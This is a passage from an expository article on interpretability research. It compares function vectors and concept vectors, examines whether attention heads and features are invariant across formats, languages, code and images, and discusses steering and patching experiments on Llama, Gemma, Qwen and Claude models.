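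In Llama 3.1 70B, the two rankings had no head in common among the top 20, one among the top 50 and six among the top 100. Two sets of 20 heads drawn at random from 5,120 would share only about 0.08 heads on average, so the lack of overlap in the top 20 is what one would expect if a head's invariance were unrelated to its causal effect. It does not show that invariant heads are less influential than others.

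Function vectors depended heavily on format. For the same relation, the vector from word pairs was nearly perpendicular to the one from multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice vectors still grouped together when the model answered with a word instead of a letter, so the kind of answer did not cause the grouping. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although they kept some trace of the format.

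### Steering with each vector

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mixed three pairs of English opposites with two translations from English into French. One prompt ended with "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the beginning of the French word for "salty" and 2% to "sweet". They then added a vector for opposites at ten times its natural strength. The table shows which continuations gained most, in percentage points.

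| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore favoured answers that fit the relation but were in the wrong language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts favoured the opening bracket of an answer such as "(a)".

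The concept vector favoured "sweet" whichever format it came from, and it also worked in Spanish. In another test, the researchers mixed Spanish opposites with translations from Spanish into English. A concept vector taken from English prompts made the model favour the Spanish opposite, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"). The vector apparently strengthened the relation between opposites, while the prompt determined the language.

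The "salty" example is a single prompt. Across relations and models, concept vectors usually had smaller effects than well-matched function vectors, but their effects varied less with the format. The results for multiple-choice questions are also less certain than they appear in the table. In the 2025 study, which used only Llama models, concept vectors from those questions worked barely better than no intervention.

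Concept vectors also seem to work only when the prompt already contains the relation. In the 2025 study, when the prompt contained a word but no examples, adding the function vector made Llama 3.1 70B produce that word's opposite 58% of the time, compared with 2% for the concept vector.

### Which part is the concept?

The concept vector is the better candidate if a concept must be general, because it corresponds to "opposite" and not to "opposite, in a multiple-choice question". If a concept must instead affect the model's output, the function vector is better. Opiełka and colleagues tested again whether the invariant heads had an effect, this time by patching outputs from one format into another. In all six combinations they tried with Llama 3.1 70B, none of the top five invariant heads was among the five heads with the largest effects.

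The concept might instead consist of the invariant heads and the function heads together. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the invariant heads could detect a relation, while the function heads apply it in the prompt's format. If so, disabling the invariant heads should weaken the function heads' contribution on ordinary prompts. They also suggest that the invariant heads could be a backup, in which case disabling them should usually change little. The study did not examine how the two sets interact, so it leaves both possibilities open.

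Someone who thinks of concepts as abilities could say that neither vector is the concept, and that a model understands opposites if it can supply and recognize them in many settings, even if it uses a different mechanism in each. But a collection of separate mechanisms would probably fail in a format unlike any in training, so good performance in unfamiliar formats would be evidence for something more general.

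The experiment doesn't rule out a single state that is both general and influential. The researchers patched heads one at a time, and if ten heads carry the same information, restoring one may do little. Many heads could also contribute to a direction that is invariant even if no individual head is. The function heads are also not wholly tied to format. Patching the most effective head's output from multiple-choice prompts into English word pairs raised the right answer's probability by 0.23 on average.

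### "Previous" and "next"

Researchers have looked for an invariant representation of some concepts and not found one. The 2025 study tested "previous" and "next" in three settings. In one, Llama had to continue a familiar order, such as the days of the week. In the other two, it had to find the nearest letter or word before or after an asterisk. For example, in the row ". a c . * b . d", the previous letter is *c* and the next is *b*.

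No head grouped its outputs by "previous" and "next" across these settings. The highest correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for opposites, categories and translations. Yet Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 98% of the questions about familiar orders and 62% of those about asterisks. Its success on both kinds of task does not show that it used one representation for both.

Opiełka and colleagues connect this to a failure to generalize. In one kind of letter puzzle, "abc" becomes "abd", so "ghi" should become "ghj", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Llama solved 35% of these puzzles with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of place and none with ten out of place. This fits the idea that it had memorized particular letter orders and lacked a general notion of "next". But it did badly even with the normal alphabet, so the puzzles may have been hard for other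 reasons, such as having only one worked example.

The search covered only representations that appear as similar directions, and the researchers acknowledge that Llama might encode "next" in another way. Whether the settings involve one concept is also debatable. Knowing that Tuesday follows Monday requires memory of a fixed order, while finding the letter after an asterisk requires only reading the prompt. People use the word "next" for both, but that does not prove they use the same mental representation.

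Conversely, Opiełka and colleagues found that the concept vector sometimes encoded the correct relation even when Llama answered wrongly. A wrong answer therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacks the concept.

### Features shared across languages

Translation is a good test of invariance because it changes nearly every word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and opposites were active. They activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

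The fraction of features that two languages share varies greatly between models. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five small models solve the same school mathematics problems in six languages, including Russian and Chinese. They kept only problems that a model solved in all six. They then used a sparse autoencoder to describe each activation vector with 128 features, and counted how many features were active in both languages of a pair.

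| Model | Parameters | Features shared, across the layers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 87% to 96% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 11% to 62% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 13% to 51% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1% to 17% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 4% to 6% |

A high figure does not necessarily mean a model has language-independent concepts. Gemma shared about 90% of its features even between different problems, so most of them cannot have been specific to a problem's content. Across the five models, the most consistently shared features tended to mark structure, such as the end of a sentence or that the answer was near.

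Bogdanov and Huang also replaced the values of the shared features in one language with their values from another. If the features were interchangeable, this should have made little difference. In Gemma, it changed the most probable next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. They then trained a second autoencoder to give the same problem similar features in every language. This made the features more similar across languages in nearly every layer of every model, but in Gemma it made the swaps more disruptive in all 16 layers tested, so similar features are not necessarily interchangeable.

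Low sharing can also be misleading. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues studied grammar in four models, including the Llama model at the bottom of the table. They searched for a direction that controls, for example, whether the verb after "The man near the cabinet" is "is" or "are". They then tested whether intervening along the same direction could change *è* to *sono* in Italian and make equivalent changes in other languages.

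Across 15 languages and three grammatical constructions, directions found in one language had a clear effect in others. They had much less effect on unrelated constructions or on the choice between arbitrary words placed after the same sentences. So a model can use a common mechanism for grammar across languages even if, by one measure, those languages share few features. The autoencoder may have split one common direction into separate features for each language, or Llama may use shared representations across languages for grammar but not for arithmetic.

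Here the researchers selected a direction for its causal effect in one language, and it also worked in others, so a model can use a direction that is invariant across languages. In the 2025 study, function vectors from English and foreign word pairs also grouped by relation, and the multiple-choice format broke up the grouping, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Changing the language of a word pair may disturb a model's mechanism less than changing the kind of question.

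Boguraev and colleagues found that interventions on grammatical mechanisms carried over better between languages with similar grammar. A universal representation of grammatical number should work equally well in every language, so the models may have overlapping mechanisms instead.

*Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English and one other language, and reports that the representation of the same English concept shifts in different directions depending on the other language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from about 77% to 84% as the English share of the training text rose from 20% to 90%. Shared features may therefore partly reflect the dominance of English.

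The effect of model size on sharing is unclear. Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to share more because they have less room for separate mechanisms, but found no significant overall effect of size between about 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters. The two Qwen models in the table also had similar profiles. Anthropic's comparison suggests that sharing increases with size, but it covers only two models.

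### Code, mathematics and images

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, varied the form more drastically. They expressed 18 concepts, such as the greatest common divisor and "if A then B; A; therefore B", in English, Chinese and French prose, in Python code, in mathematical notation and as structured steps. In all five models, activations grouped more by form than by concept. The correlation with form was between 0.43 and 0.53, while the correlation with concept rose from 0.10 in the smallest model to at most 0.20 in the larger ones.

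The weaker grouping by concept still carried considerable information. A probe trained to identify the concept in one form and tested on another was right 33% of the time in the smallest model and 54% to 60% of the time in models with seven or eight billion parameters, compared with under 6% for guessing. Yuan and Su also report that 20% to 23% of neurons in some middle layers were "format-agnostic", with no clear trend by model size. But they counted a neuron as format-agnostic if the evenness of its activity across forms was above a 90th-percentile cutoff, so the figure shows where such neurons are concentrated but is little evidence of whether larger models have more of them.

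The researchers averaged each concept's activations over all six forms to isolate what the forms share, then found the ten directions along which the averages differed most. When they replaced only an activation's components along these directions with those from another form, 90% to 96% of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same, compared with 44% to 56% when they replaced the whole activation. Removing the ten directions disrupted the output, so the model was apparently using them. Without that result, the replacement test would be weak evidence, because replacing components that the model ignores would also preserve its output.

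Patching whole activations from English prose into mathematics preserved about 70% of the most probable tokens, compared with about 20% for code. Yuan and Su suggest that models separate statements of fact from procedures. However, patching from English into Chinese prose preserved only 27% to 50%, even though both state facts. These percentages may partly reflect which symbols usually come next in each form.

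There is less evidence about images. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to photographs as well as text, and the 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a case in which researchers could tell from Claude's activations that an image showed a face. These examples show that text and images can share a representation, but not what fraction of a model's features respond to both.

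### One state for several tasks

The strongest evidence that a single representation can serve several tasks comes from the same paper. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the part of an activation that a few of their word directions can reproduce. The name refers to the Jacobian, the table of derivatives from which they calculated the directions. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Because they averaged each direction's effect on the output over a thousand texts, their method favours states that are influential and general. Opiełka and colleagues ranked heads separately for each property, which could miss such states.

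Replacing the direction for France with the one for China changed Claude's answers to questions about France's capital, language and continent. The method did not guarantee this result, because it selects directions only for making Claude more likely to produce a particular word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds a question about currency, which Claude answered with "Yuan" after the same swap. Anthropic argues that all the answers must depend on one shared representation, because if each answer depended on a separate copy, the swap could have changed only one of them.

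The experiment is better evidence for a common code than for a single stored copy. The researchers made the swap at every word and across many layers, so it could have altered several copies at once, provided they all used the same direction. A concept may require only a common code, just as a word can appear many times in a book with the same meaning.

The same representation can also work across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answered 大 ("big"), and the English words "big" and "bigger" were present in its middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the directions for these words with those for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long"). Directions identified by English words thus determined a Chinese answer, which fits other evidence that models do some of their work in representations close to English.

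Claude doesn't use this code for everything. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages with lines of a fixed width. They asked it to continue each passage, to report how many characters a line had, or to give the first letter of that number. For one passage, Claude answered "46" and "F". After the researchers replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, it answered "65" and "S". When Claude continued the passage, no numbers appeared in the J-space before the change, and the change had no effect on where it broke the lines. The pattern was similar across eleven passages.

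Claude therefore had information about line length in all three tasks, but only its answers to the two questions depended on the state for the number. People can also keep their handwriting within a margin by eye and count letters only when someone asks. If that is a fair comparison, a system can sometimes respond to a quantity without using a concept of the number. The concept has to be available when a task requires thinking about the number, such as finding the first letter of its name.
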